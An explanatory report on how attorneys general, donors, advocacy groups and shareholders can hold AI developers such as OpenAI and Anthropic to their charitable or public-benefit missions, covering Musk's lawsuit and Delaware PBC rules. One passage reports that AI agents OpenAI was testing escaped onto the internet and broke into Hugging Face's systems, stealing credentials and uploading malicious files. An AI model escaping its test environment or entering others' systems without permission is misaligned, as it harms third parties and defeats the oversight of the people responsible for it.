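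The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed on 29 April 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026) explains that the Court held the injury begins when the state makes the demand, and that a promise of confidentiality does not remove it. A charity can therefore go to federal court as soon as it receives such a subpoena. The Court didn't decide whether New Jersey could ultimately get the names, and its judgment in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) sent the case back for further proceedings.

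For an AI charity, the practical effect is probably modest. Board minutes, valuations and safety reviews don't identify private donors, and an attorney general who leaves donors out of a subpoena avoids most of the problem. A case about the donors themselves would be harder, for example if an investigator suspected that some had received cheap shares in the charity's company in return for their gifts.

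### Notice of major transactions

California requires charities to report some transactions in advance because they are hard to reverse. According to the Urban Institute's *State of the Nonprofit Regulatory Environment in California*, a charity must generally give the attorney general 20 days' written notice before selling all or substantially all of its assets. The California Attorney General's *Notices and Requests to the Attorney General* defines "all or substantially all" as at least 75 percent of the assets' value.

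A charity can't avoid the rule by splitting up a deal. Suppose a charity with $100 million in assets sells a building for $40 million, then sells shares to the same buyer for another $40 million. Neither sale reaches 75 percent of its assets, but the attorney general can treat them as a single transaction totaling 80 percent, especially if one sale depended on the other.

The test is based on market value, which is a poor measure of what matters when a charity controls an AI company. If it applied to the OpenAI Foundation, and the Foundation's only asset were its $130 billion stake, the Foundation could sell almost $97.5 billion of shares without giving notice. It might also be able to give up its right to appoint the company's directors without notice, if that right alone had a low enough market value. OpenAI's agreement with California addresses this gap by requiring 21 days' notice before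 the Foundation consents to a change of control or a change in the company's mission.

Charities can also ask for the attorney general's view before they act. A charity can request a ruling on whether the office would oppose a change to its founding documents. It can also request approval to do business with one of its own directors, but must supply the price, an estimate of fair market value, the board's minutes and any alternatives it considered. The office tries to answer within 60 days. If it approves the deal, no court can later grant a remedy for self-dealing.

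These requests and the replies go into a public file, except for confidential material such as trade secrets. Outsiders can therefore learn much more about them than about an IRS examination.

### Negotiated undertakings

According to Carlson and Calder, an attorney general who finds a problem can respond in ways that range from an informal meeting to a full investigation and trial, with negotiation and mediation in between.

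A negotiated agreement can include terms that a court would be unlikely to impose. For instance, OpenAI's nonprofit agreed to pay for experts whom California's attorney general hires to review its major transactions. Negotiating also spares the attorney general the risk of losing in court. He usually has to give something up in return, and here he agreed not to object to the restructuring, provided that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information. Such agreements can also be enforceable, and this one sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

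### What a court can order

If the attorney general sues, a judge can choose from a wide range of orders. The table lists the main ones from mildest to most severe, with a hypothetical example of each at a charity that controls an AI company.

| Order | What it does | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting | Makes directors explain what the charity received, spent and still holds | Find out what the charity got for technology it transferred to the company |
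| Injunction | Forbids or requires a particular act | Stop the charity from giving up its right to appoint the company's board |
| Repayment | Makes people return property or compensate the charity | Recover a director's secret profit on a deal with the company |
| Removal of directors | Takes away their seats, sometimes with a ban on returning | Replace directors who put their own shares ahead of the mission |
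| Receiver | Puts an outsider in charge of the charity or its property | Have a neutral person cast the charity's votes for a time |
| Redirection of assets | Moves property to a similar charitable purpose | Transfer the shares to another charity concerned with AI safety |
| Dissolution | Ends the corporation and sends what is left to other charities | Close a charity that has become a front for private business |

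The most severe orders for the charity aren't necessarily the most severe for the company. Dissolving the OpenAI Foundation could free OpenAI Group from the only shareholder with a legal duty to put the mission first. If the attorney general wanted to make the company safer, replacing the Foundation's directors would usually make more sense.

Howard Hughes was the sole trustee of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that owned Hughes Aircraft. After he died in 1976, Delaware's attorney general went to court over who should control the institute. In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), the institute conceded that the attorney general had authority to see that it was properly run. The Court of Chancery appointed new trustees in 1984, and a year later they sold Hughes Aircraft to General Motors for about $5 billion. The court was filling a vacancy, though, which is much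 easier to justify than removing directors who want to stay.

When a charity can no longer sensibly carry out its original purpose, courts redirect its assets through a procedure called cy pres. Under a Delaware statute, the Court of Chancery chooses a new use that fulfils the creator's intention as nearly as possible. The statute refers to trusts, so it's less clear how strictly it would bind a court dealing with a corporation like the OpenAI Foundation. It's also not obvious which use would be closest to OpenAI's mission. A judge might have to choose between a rival AI developer, a safety research institute and a fund that helps people who lose their jobs to AI.

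Under Government Code section 12591, a California court can't modify or end a charitable trust unless the attorney general is a party. The Delaware Supreme Court described a similar general rule in *Trustees of New Castle Common v. Gordy* (1952). The requirement prevents a charity and a friendly opponent from agreeing in court to release property from its charitable purpose.

In California, a successful attorney general can also recover the reasonable costs of the case, including lawyers, auditors and expert witnesses. Downey Brand's *Another Shiner* (2020) reports a ruling that confirmed a large award of this kind. The judge divides the bill fairly between the charity and the individual defendants, so some of the money may come from the assets the attorney general was trying to protect. If the suit was frivolous, the judge can make the state pay the charity's costs instead.

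### Two New York cases

In June 2018, New York's attorney general sued the Donald J. Trump Foundation, alleging that Trump had used its money to help his 2016 presidential campaign and to settle legal claims against his businesses. The foundation agreed in December to dissolve under court supervision. In November 2019, Justice Saliann Scarpulla ordered Trump to pay $2 million for breaching his duties to the foundation. Eight charities shared that money and the foundation's remaining $1.8 million or so.

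New York's attorney general, Letitia James, got less than she asked for in a long case against the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group incorporated in the state. She sued in August 2020 to dissolve the NRA, accusing its leaders of spending its money on themselves. Justice Joel Cohen dismissed the dissolution claims in March 2022, ruling that milder remedies could deal with the alleged misconduct.

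The rest of the case went to trial. In February 2024 a jury found that Wayne LaPierre, the NRA's longtime leader, had cost the organisation $5.4 million. He had already repaid about $1 million, which left him owing $4.35 million. The jury also ordered the former finance chief, Wilson Phillips, to pay $2 million. That July, Cohen barred LaPierre from paid positions at the NRA for ten years but refused to appoint an independent monitor.

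Both cases were about money that insiders had spent improperly, which investigators could trace through bank records and invoices. Neither court had to decide whether a board had chosen a bad way to pursue its mission. That would be the central issue if an attorney general challenged an AI company's decision to release a powerful model, and the law gives directors much more protection on that issue.

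### How far judges defer to directors

The most important Delaware case is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a state supreme court decision about a family foundation run by Fred Kirby. The foundation's certificate required at least three members, but for eleven years Kirby was the only one. He then appointed his wife and children, hid this from his fellow directors for two years, and removed his siblings from the board. The siblings and the attorney general sued.

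The court agreed that Kirby had violated the certificate, but it left him in office. His new appointments had ended the violation, and nobody had proved that he profited from his conduct or that the foundation lost money. Its assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million under his management.

The judges said they could not second-guess the wisdom of a charity's valid decisions any more than they could a business's. But they added that people who control a charity have a particular obligation to further its purpose and protect its property. An action is beyond the corporation's powers if it poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to the charity's aims, even if the directors followed the correct procedure.

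It's hard to say how this test would apply to an AI developer. Suppose the OpenAI Foundation let its company release a model despite warnings from safety staff. The attorney general could argue that the release threatened the mission. The directors could reply that the model would help millions of people and pay for more safety research. A judge would be reluctant to choose between those predictions. The attorney general would have a better case if the directors had never read the warnings, because Carlson and Calder note that the duty of care requires directors to make informed decisions.

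Judges are stricter about conflicts of interest. The Kirby foundation had sold its shares in a company called Alleghany back to the company. All four of the foundation's directors owned Alleghany stock, so none could approve the sale independently, and the court required proof that both the negotiations and the price were fair. The court found that both were fair, because the foundation had bargained for more than a month and received the market price, while any other buyer would probably have wanted a discount. The attorney general argued that the foundation should also have received part of the $26 million that Alleghany saved in tax, but the judges disagreed.

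Two of the Kirby directors also sat on Alleghany's board, which the court treated as a possible motive for favouring the company. By the same reasoning, directors of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group might count as conflicted when the two make a deal. Approval by independent Foundation directors would make that deal much harder to challenge, which is one reason it matters whether the Foundation has directors who don't also serve on the Group's board.

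### Time limits

California's attorney general generally has ten years to sue after a claim arises, under *Government Code section 12596*. The limit also covers suits against people who help directors break the law, possibly including advisers or business partners. If OpenAI's 2019 transfer of assets to its new business gave rise to a claim at the time, the deadline would be in 2029.

The time limit for self-dealing claims can be much shorter. If a charity formed in California files a full written notice of a deal with one of its directors, the attorney general has only two years from the filing to seek remedies. This encourages charities to disclose such deals, but an overworked office can lose a claim if it doesn't act on the notice in time.

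Delay can rule out a remedy in Delaware too. The judges in Oberly thought a timely suit would have forced Kirby to appoint more members, but the case reached them too late. They also said that an attorney general who fails to challenge a deal in which directors have an interest effectively ratifies it on behalf of the beneficiaries.

### Politics and staffing

Voters elect the attorneys general of California and Delaware. This makes each attorney general accountable to the state's voters, but not to the beneficiaries of a charity whose mission covers the whole world.

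Local interests seem to have mattered a great deal in one case that Brody's article discusses. In 2002, the trust that funds a Pennsylvania school for disadvantaged children planned to sell its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion for the business. Employees and residents of the town of Hershey protested, and the state's attorney general, who was running for governor, won an injunction against the sale. The trust then gave up the plan.

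The sale might well have been good for the children, since it would have diversified the trust's investments. Pennsylvania nevertheless made such sales harder. A guide from the DCBA, a county bar association, describes a rule requiring a charitable trust to give 60 days' notice before it gives up control of a listed company.

OpenAI's agreement with California also mentions jobs and tax revenue, and it commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in the state, subject to the directors' duties. It's hard to see how keeping the headquarters there helps humanity as a whole. An official who values a large employer might also hesitate to punish it.

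Politics can also lead to too much enforcement. First Choice and similar centres say Democratic officials investigated them because of their views, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight*. The officials say they were checking whether the centres misled patients and donors. An AI company that had criticised a governor could make the same complaint. A broad mission would make the suspicion harder to dispel, because an attorney general could almost always find some way the company had fallen short of it.

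Staffing may be the more common constraint. A survey of state charity offices reproduced in Open Casebook's *Non-Profit Corporations, Charities, and Foundations* found that only 13 jurisdictions had a charities bureau within the attorney general's office. Another 14 assigned the work to consumer protection. In 59 percent of states, several agencies or offices shared responsibility.

Delaware's director of consumer protection, for example, represented the attorney general in the Marks Foundation case in 2026. The foundation's only director had died, and his widow had given away about $80,000 of its money before she was validly appointed to run it. The attorney general accepted her as the new director but opposed backdating her appointment to cover the gifts, and the magistrate recommended refusing her request.

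The same department spent more than a year reviewing OpenAI's restructuring and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company. Hiring experts works well for a single transaction, but it's harder to sustain for years of checking whether a company is keeping its promises. In the Oberly case, Delaware's attorney general warned that beneficiaries shouldn't have to depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court replied that Delaware law unambiguously gives the attorney general the job of protecting them.

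## Who else can take a company to court over its mission?

Apart from the attorney general, only a few people have standing (the right to sue) to enforce a charity's purpose. Elon Musk could sue OpenAI because he had been one of its first large donors. His case went to a three-week trial in 2026, but he lost because he had sued too late. Several advocacy groups have also sued OpenAI, but they relied on California's business law because charity law gave them no obvious way to sue.

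### Why the law lets so few people sue

If everyone who stood to benefit from a charity could sue it, about eight billion people could sue OpenAI, because its mission is to benefit all of humanity. Some might sue it for releasing a model too early, and others for holding the same model back. Even if OpenAI won every case, it would spend a lot on lawyers. Leaving enforcement to the attorney general avoids these lawsuits, though that office has limited time and money.

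California's Supreme Court loosened the rule in Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons (1964). It let some of the trustees sue to stop the majority from turning the college into a conventional medical school, since it saw no reason why private suits shouldn't supplement the attorney general's power. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over Musk's case, explains the decision in her January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). She writes that the Holt court wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation" by the general public, and that trustees posed less of a threat because they are few and already have a duty to manage the charity.

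### Directors, members, donors and relators

Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code lists who can sue over a breach of charitable trust. The list includes the charity itself, its officers and directors, members acting in its name, people with a contractual or property interest in the assets, the attorney general, and anyone the attorney general authorises.

Directors are the best placed to sue, because they see the board papers and know what management has told them. But a director who objects to the majority's plans may not stay on the board for long. Elon Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that, because he was no longer a director, his standing had to come from an interest in OpenAI's assets. By the same reasoning, the directors who lost their seats after dismissing Sam Altman in November 2023 would have found it hard to sue afterwards.

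"Members" here means people with legal rights in a nonprofit, such as the right to vote for its directors. Someone who pays a museum an annual fee for free entry usually isn't a member in this sense, and many charities have no such members.

A relator is a private person whom the attorney general authorises to sue. The relator normally pays for the case, but the attorney general keeps control of it. California's attorney general refused Musk relator status in April 2025.

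The law on donors has changed. American courts often consult the Restatement of Trusts, the American Law Institute's summary of trust law. Under the 1959 version, a settlor, the person who creates a trust, could not sue to enforce a charitable one. The 2012 version allows suits by settlors and by anyone else with a "special interest" in the trust, meaning a stake that the general public doesn't share.

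In L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation (2005), a California court had already let a donor sue over its gift even though the attorney general could have done so. The donor had endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery to support basic science, then complained that the university hadn't appointed anyone qualified.

To sue, a donor still needs to have given the money for a specific purpose. According to the Restatement, a gift to a hospital for medical research can create a charitable trust, but a gift for the hospital's general purposes doesn't. Most people who give a charity $100 online would therefore have no right to sue if it changed its mission.

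None of this helps anyone who wants to hold Anthropic to its mission, because only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation to enforce its mission.

### Musk's gifts and his claims

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million. He contributed $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for its office rent until September 2020. Most of the total went through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts run by financial firms. The donor gives up ownership of the money, takes a tax deduction immediately, and later advises the firm where to send it.

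Musk filed the case in August 2024 with 26 claims, of which two mattered most in the end. One was breach of charitable trust. Musk said he had given OpenAI money on the condition that it remain a nonprofit and be open source, sharing its technology publicly. The other was unjust enrichment, a claim that the defendants had kept a benefit at his expense and ought to return it. He also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI breach its duties.

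In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her as calling it "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a trust. She indicated that if they had, she would be inclined to stop the company from escaping the nonprofit's control (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI (2025) then asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. It argued that Musk had no special interest in the money, and that he had given up any legal connection to it by using donor-advised funds. She rejected both arguments in January 2026, finding that Musk had standing as the settlor of the alleged trust and that the funds had sent the money where he advised. She wrote that ruling otherwise would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce. The two sides disputed whether he had attached conditions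 to his gifts, so she left that question for trial.

OpenAI also argued that section 5142 didn't apply to a charity incorporated in Delaware. The judge disagreed, because OpenAI had built up its assets and done most of its work in California. The ruling could make it easier for other donors to sue charities that incorporate in one state and operate in another. But it is one federal trial judge's reading of state law, so it doesn't bind California's courts, and no appeals court has reviewed it.

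By the time of the trial, Musk wanted $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft for OpenAI's charitable arm. He also wanted OpenAI to become a nonprofit again, and Altman and Greg Brockman to lose their posts, according to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'*.

The $150 billion was almost 4,000 times what Musk had donated. If OpenAI Group had paid the whole amount to the OpenAI Foundation, the charity's net gain would have been about $111 billion, because it would have borne about $39 billion of the cost through its 26 percent stake in the company. Microsoft, employees and other investors would have borne the other $111 billion.

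### The evidence

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum with a gift shop. The shop is fine, he told jurors, but it "can't loot the museum and sell the Picassos." The Next Web reported that Molo said the turning point was January 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion.

Some of the best evidence for Musk came from OpenAI's own files. In September 2017, he told his co-founders that he would stop funding them unless they committed to staying a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman gave a similar assurance. But that November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he couldn't claim to be committed to the nonprofit, and that if they became a "b-corp" (a for-profit company with a social purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie." He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk.

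After OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, the nonprofit moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company. Investors could take more than $250 billion in profits before the nonprofit received what was left. In 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that it could become a closed, for-profit business.

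OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations came with no promise to stay a nonprofit, and that he had wanted a for-profit company himself. At one point he proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow." Altman testified that Musk had wanted to be chief executive. Altman had sent Musk the proposed terms of the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. Musk didn't reply to either message, but that March he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company.

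Law professors Daniel Hemel of New York University and John Coates of Harvard both testified that they saw nothing wrong with OpenAI's for-profit company. Coates said it had generated around $200 billion in value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, said Microsoft's revenue from the partnership had reached $9.5 billion by March 2025.

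Coates's figure is good evidence against the charge that insiders had stripped the charity of its wealth. It's weaker evidence against the claim that Musk gave money for open research, because a charity can grow richer by selling assets at market price and still lose what a donor meant to support.

A week before the verdict, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) noted that neither side had produced a decisive document. The judge said that the trial, like many others, depended on whom the jurors believed. The jurors decided the case based on the dates involved, so they didn't have to choose between the two accounts of OpenAI's founding.

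### What the jury decided

On 18 May 2026, after about 90 minutes of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, because judges have the final say on claims like these, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding at once. She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot, according to Gold and Delouya in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*.

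Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, as The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains. That time can start when the person suing discovers the wrong, or has good reason to, rather than when the wrong occurs. Since Musk sued in August 2024, his trust claim was in time only if he had no reason to know of the breach before August 2021. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for his other claims as August 2022 for unjust enrichment and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft.

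Musk said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, but his own statements made that hard to believe. He testified that he had begun to suspect he was being "swindled" as early as 2017. In September 2020, after Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 model, he wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft."

Under the verdict form, jurors were to skip the remaining questions on any claim they found had been filed too late. So neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unfairly. The verdict therefore doesn't support what either side said afterward. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt described the company as faithful to its mission, and Musk said that the only question was *when* its leaders had stolen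 the charity.

The time limit for suing doesn't start while the victim has no reason to know of the wrongdoing. Musk therefore had the rule roughly backwards when he also complained that the judge had given people "a free license to loot charities" if they could keep it quiet for a few years. A donor who notices and waits too long does lose the right to sue, but California's attorney general, who generally has ten years, may still have time.

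### The state of the appeal

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but a party normally can't appeal until the judge has dealt with every claim. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had split the case into two phases, and Musk's claims about competition and false advertising were still undecided. On 19 May he asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the first phase so that he could appeal sooner.

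She had not granted that request by 10 August 2026, and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's Chinese-language legal analysis *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. Reports that Musk's side has gone to the Ninth Circuit concern a separate case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

The second phase may also end early. In June the judge expressed doubts about the remaining claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI. In July she appointed a mediator, R. David Proctor, to try to settle the whole dispute. If he succeeds, the courts may never decide whether OpenAI broke a promise to its early donors.

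### Can a rival protect the public?

OpenAI's lawyers portrayed the case as an attack by a competitor. Musk founded xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI the following year. Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, told jurors in his opening statement that they were there because Musk "didn't get his way with OpenAI" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Plenty of evidence supports this view. The remedies Musk wanted would have removed a competitor's chief executive and disrupted its plans to sell shares to the public. Meanwhile SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was preparing for its own share sale. Musk had also exchanged texts with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about buying OpenAI together.

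Musk's companies have brought other cases against OpenAI that are unrelated to charity. A judge dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit in June 2026, finding that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced a former engineer to steal anything, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Another suit accuses OpenAI and Apple of conspiring to monopolise the chatbot market. Apple settled in September 2026 on undisclosed terms, and the case against OpenAI goes to trial in Texas in March 2027, according to the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

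In April 2026, the month the trial opened, OpenAI asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk. A charity's supervisors have a legitimate interest in whether someone is using the courts to damage it. But OpenAI was also asking the officials who supervise it to investigate its most persistent critic. If officials routinely investigated critics at a charity's request, donors with honest complaints would have another reason to keep quiet.

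Musk could be trying to hurt a competitor and still be right that OpenAI broke its promises. His motive even had a public benefit, because few disinterested people could have paid for such an extremely expensive case. The lawsuit revealed Brockman's notes, Microsoft's internal emails and information about outside business holdings. An attorney general could have demanded many of the same documents, but might have kept them confidential.

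Musk's wish for the money to go to the charity also counts in his favour. However, OpenAI (2026) complained in a court filing that he had changed the remedies he sought only days earlier, on the eve of trial, and dropped the only one he had been pursuing. Someone whose main concern was the charity would probably have asked sooner for the money to go to it.

A rival's lawsuit can be a good way to uncover facts, but it shouldn't be relied on to decide what the public receives, mainly because the rival can settle. The confidential mediation covers the whole dispute, including the competition claims, so Musk could agree not to appeal over the charitable trust in return for something useful to xAI, and the public would get nothing. A relator has less freedom to make such a deal because the attorney general controls the case.

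### The suits by nonprofit groups

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 29 September, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST alleges that about 700 agents took part, stealing credentials and uploading malicious files. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST wants an order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission, along with changes to how the company develops AI. OpenAI called the incident serious but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit".

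Then, on 12 November, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund filed a broader suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens by quoting the companies' leaders on the dangers of their own technology and arguing that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm.

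One of the lawyers is Matthew Platkin, who as New Jersey's attorney general issued the subpoena in the First Choice case. In that job he could have sued a New Jersey charity for abandoning its purpose. His new clients can't sue OpenAI on that ground, because they aren't its directors, members or donors, and the attorney general hasn't made them relators. The nonprofits that complained about OpenAI in April 2025 couldn't sue for the same reason, so they petitioned the attorney general to do it.

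California's Unfair Competition Law is open to more plaintiffs. It prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a private plaintiff who has lost money or property because of one can sue. LASST says OpenAI broke the state's anti-hacking law. It bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it spent dealing with the incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. The November plaintiffs also say they had to divert resources from other work. They allege a public nuisance, meaning harm to the public's health or enjoyment of its surroundings, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

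This theory of standing has some support in California, where the state's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association had spent staff time responding to the insurer's policy (California Medical Association v. Aetna, 2023). Money spent on the lawsuit itself doesn't count. Federal courts are stricter. In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court held that an organisation can't "spend its way into standing" by paying for research and advocacy against something it opposes. LASST says it spent its resources educating regulators and the public, which sounds a lot like advocacy, so it made sense to file in state court.

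Charity law would also have suited these groups' aims poorly. Google, Meta and SpaceX aren't charities and no charity controls them, so a suit based on charitable purpose could have targeted only OpenAI. The plaintiffs would then have had to prove that OpenAI's conduct violated its mission, but their complaint is that the conduct is dangerous regardless of the mission.

Private plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law to get an order stopping a practice, and sometimes the return of money, but not to replace a charity's directors or redirect its assets. An order halting work at five of the largest AI developers would be extraordinary, and a judge might well prefer to leave that decision to legislators. LASST's request is much narrower and has a better chance, because a judge can forbid unauthorised hacking without deciding how fast AI should advance.

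California's attorney general can enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose without anyone's permission. Yet even he alleged deception and public nuisance when he sued the company on 16 November, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

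## What does a public benefit corporation owe to its stated purpose?

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both subject to Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations (PBCs). OpenAI also has to answer to charity law because a charity controls it, but Anthropic does not, so its legal duty to its mission comes from the PBC rules. Directors of a PBC must consider the company's stated purpose, but they can largely decide how much weight to give it. Shareholders can also vote to drop PBC status. Anthropic has tried to make up for these weaknesses with a trust that elects directors, though the company's founders and employees can now overrule the trust if they act together.

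### The duty to balance

Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, sections 361 to 368 of the state's corporation law, requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation (section 362). The benefit can be almost any good effect, or reduction in a bad effect, on people, communities or interests other than the shareholders' own. A company could choose cleaning rivers or supporting opera, for example. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, the company's purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

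People who agree with that purpose can still disagree about what it requires. Jill Fisch, a business law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, says in HeadTopics' *Anthropic's massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations* that the meaning of socially responsible AI is "just really contestable" at the moment.

Section 365 requires directors to balance the stated benefit, shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects, but doesn't rank them. A director's decision satisfies this duty if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

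Suppose safety staff ask to delay a new model by three months, which would cost the company $5 billion in revenue. A board that studies the request has done its duty if it grants the delay, and also if it refuses, as long as a sensible person could have refused too.

Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself stop a director from counting as "disinterested" in these decisions, unless it would create a conflict of interest at an ordinary corporation. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), and two of them are directors. Those stakes alone wouldn't disqualify the two from voting on whether to delay a profitable model.

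If criminals used a company's AI model to shut down a town's water supply, the town might be able to sue the company under ordinary negligence law. But only shareholders can enforce the duty to balance, so the town couldn't sue the directors for giving its interests too little weight.

Even a shareholder who won such a case would be unlikely to collect money from the directors. Delaware companies can use their certificates to shield directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365, a director's failure to balance the required interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose unless the director had a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise. A court is more likely to order that a decision be reconsidered or an action stopped.

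These are minimum standards, and a company can add stricter ones to its certificate, as OpenAI Group has for decisions about safety and security.

### Reports and lawsuits

At least once every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Section 366 requires the statement to include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the results. The board chooses the objectives and standards, so it is largely assessing its own performance. A company doesn't have to publish the statement or hire an outside assessor unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

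An AI company could set an objective of publishing more safety research, count its papers, and truthfully report success in the same year that it released a model its own safety staff opposed.

Under section 367, shareholders of a private company who object can sue only if together they own at least 2 percent of its outstanding shares on the day they file. Ubirata Online puts OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 at $852 billion, so 2 percent is about $17 billion. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation each own far more than this, but an employee with $5 million in shares could sue only with other shareholders who own the rest of the 2 percent.

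The threshold drops when a company lists its shares on a national stock exchange, because plaintiffs then need only 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and closed that day at $97.17 a share, which valued it at about $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Two percent of the company would have cost $26 billion, but $2 million bought about 20,600 shares. A thousand people with 21 shares each could have met the threshold together.

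Going public puts a company under more pressure to make money, but it also makes the duty to balance profit with the public interest much easier to enforce. An advocacy group with a modest endowment could buy enough shares to sue Anthropic. Because it would be suing on the company's behalf, it would generally need to have owned stock when the disputed decision was made. Other shareholders could sue under the same duty, arguing that directors had given the public too much weight relative to profit.

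Courts have had few opportunities to decide when a PBC has neglected its purpose too much. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports very little public litigation against directors over a company's purpose. That is unsurprising, since fewer than two dozen PBCs and similar companies have listed shares. The lack of cases is weak evidence about whether PBCs have kept to their purposes, because hardly anyone has been in a position to sue.

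### Leaving the form

Delaware used to make it hard for a company to become a PBC or stop being one. Section 363 of Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) required two-thirds of the voting shares to approve either change. The original act of the Delaware General Assembly also gave appraisal rights to shareholders who objected to their company becoming a PBC, so they could have a court set a fair price for their shares and make the company buy them.

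In 2020 the legislature removed both the special two-thirds vote and the special appraisal rights. A PBC can now give up its status the way it would make most other changes to its certificate. The board proposes an amendment, and a majority of the voting shares must approve it, unless the certificate sets a higher threshold. Investors who want to keep the public purpose now need half the votes to block a change, up from a little over a third.

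The 2020 amendments also established that owning stock doesn't in itself create a conflict, and they made protection from damages the default. They extended the ownership threshold from derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, to every kind of lawsuit over balancing. These changes probably made founders more willing to try the form, but they weakened the legal means of holding founders to the company's stated purpose.

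The only remaining part of section 363 bans mergers between PBCs and nonprofit corporations that have no stock, so a charity can't simply merge into a PBC.

A company can drop its public benefit status with little public notice, as Elon Musk's xAI did. It incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC, and had dropped the status by May 2024. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its founding mission. The change at xAI became widely known only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it from state records.

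Giving up benefit status is so much easier than converting a charity because there are no charitable assets to protect. xAI's money and technology belonged to the company before the change and still belonged to it afterwards. It had no other charity to compensate and no attorney general to satisfy. (British community interest companies are stricter, because the law locks most of their assets into community use.)

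### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

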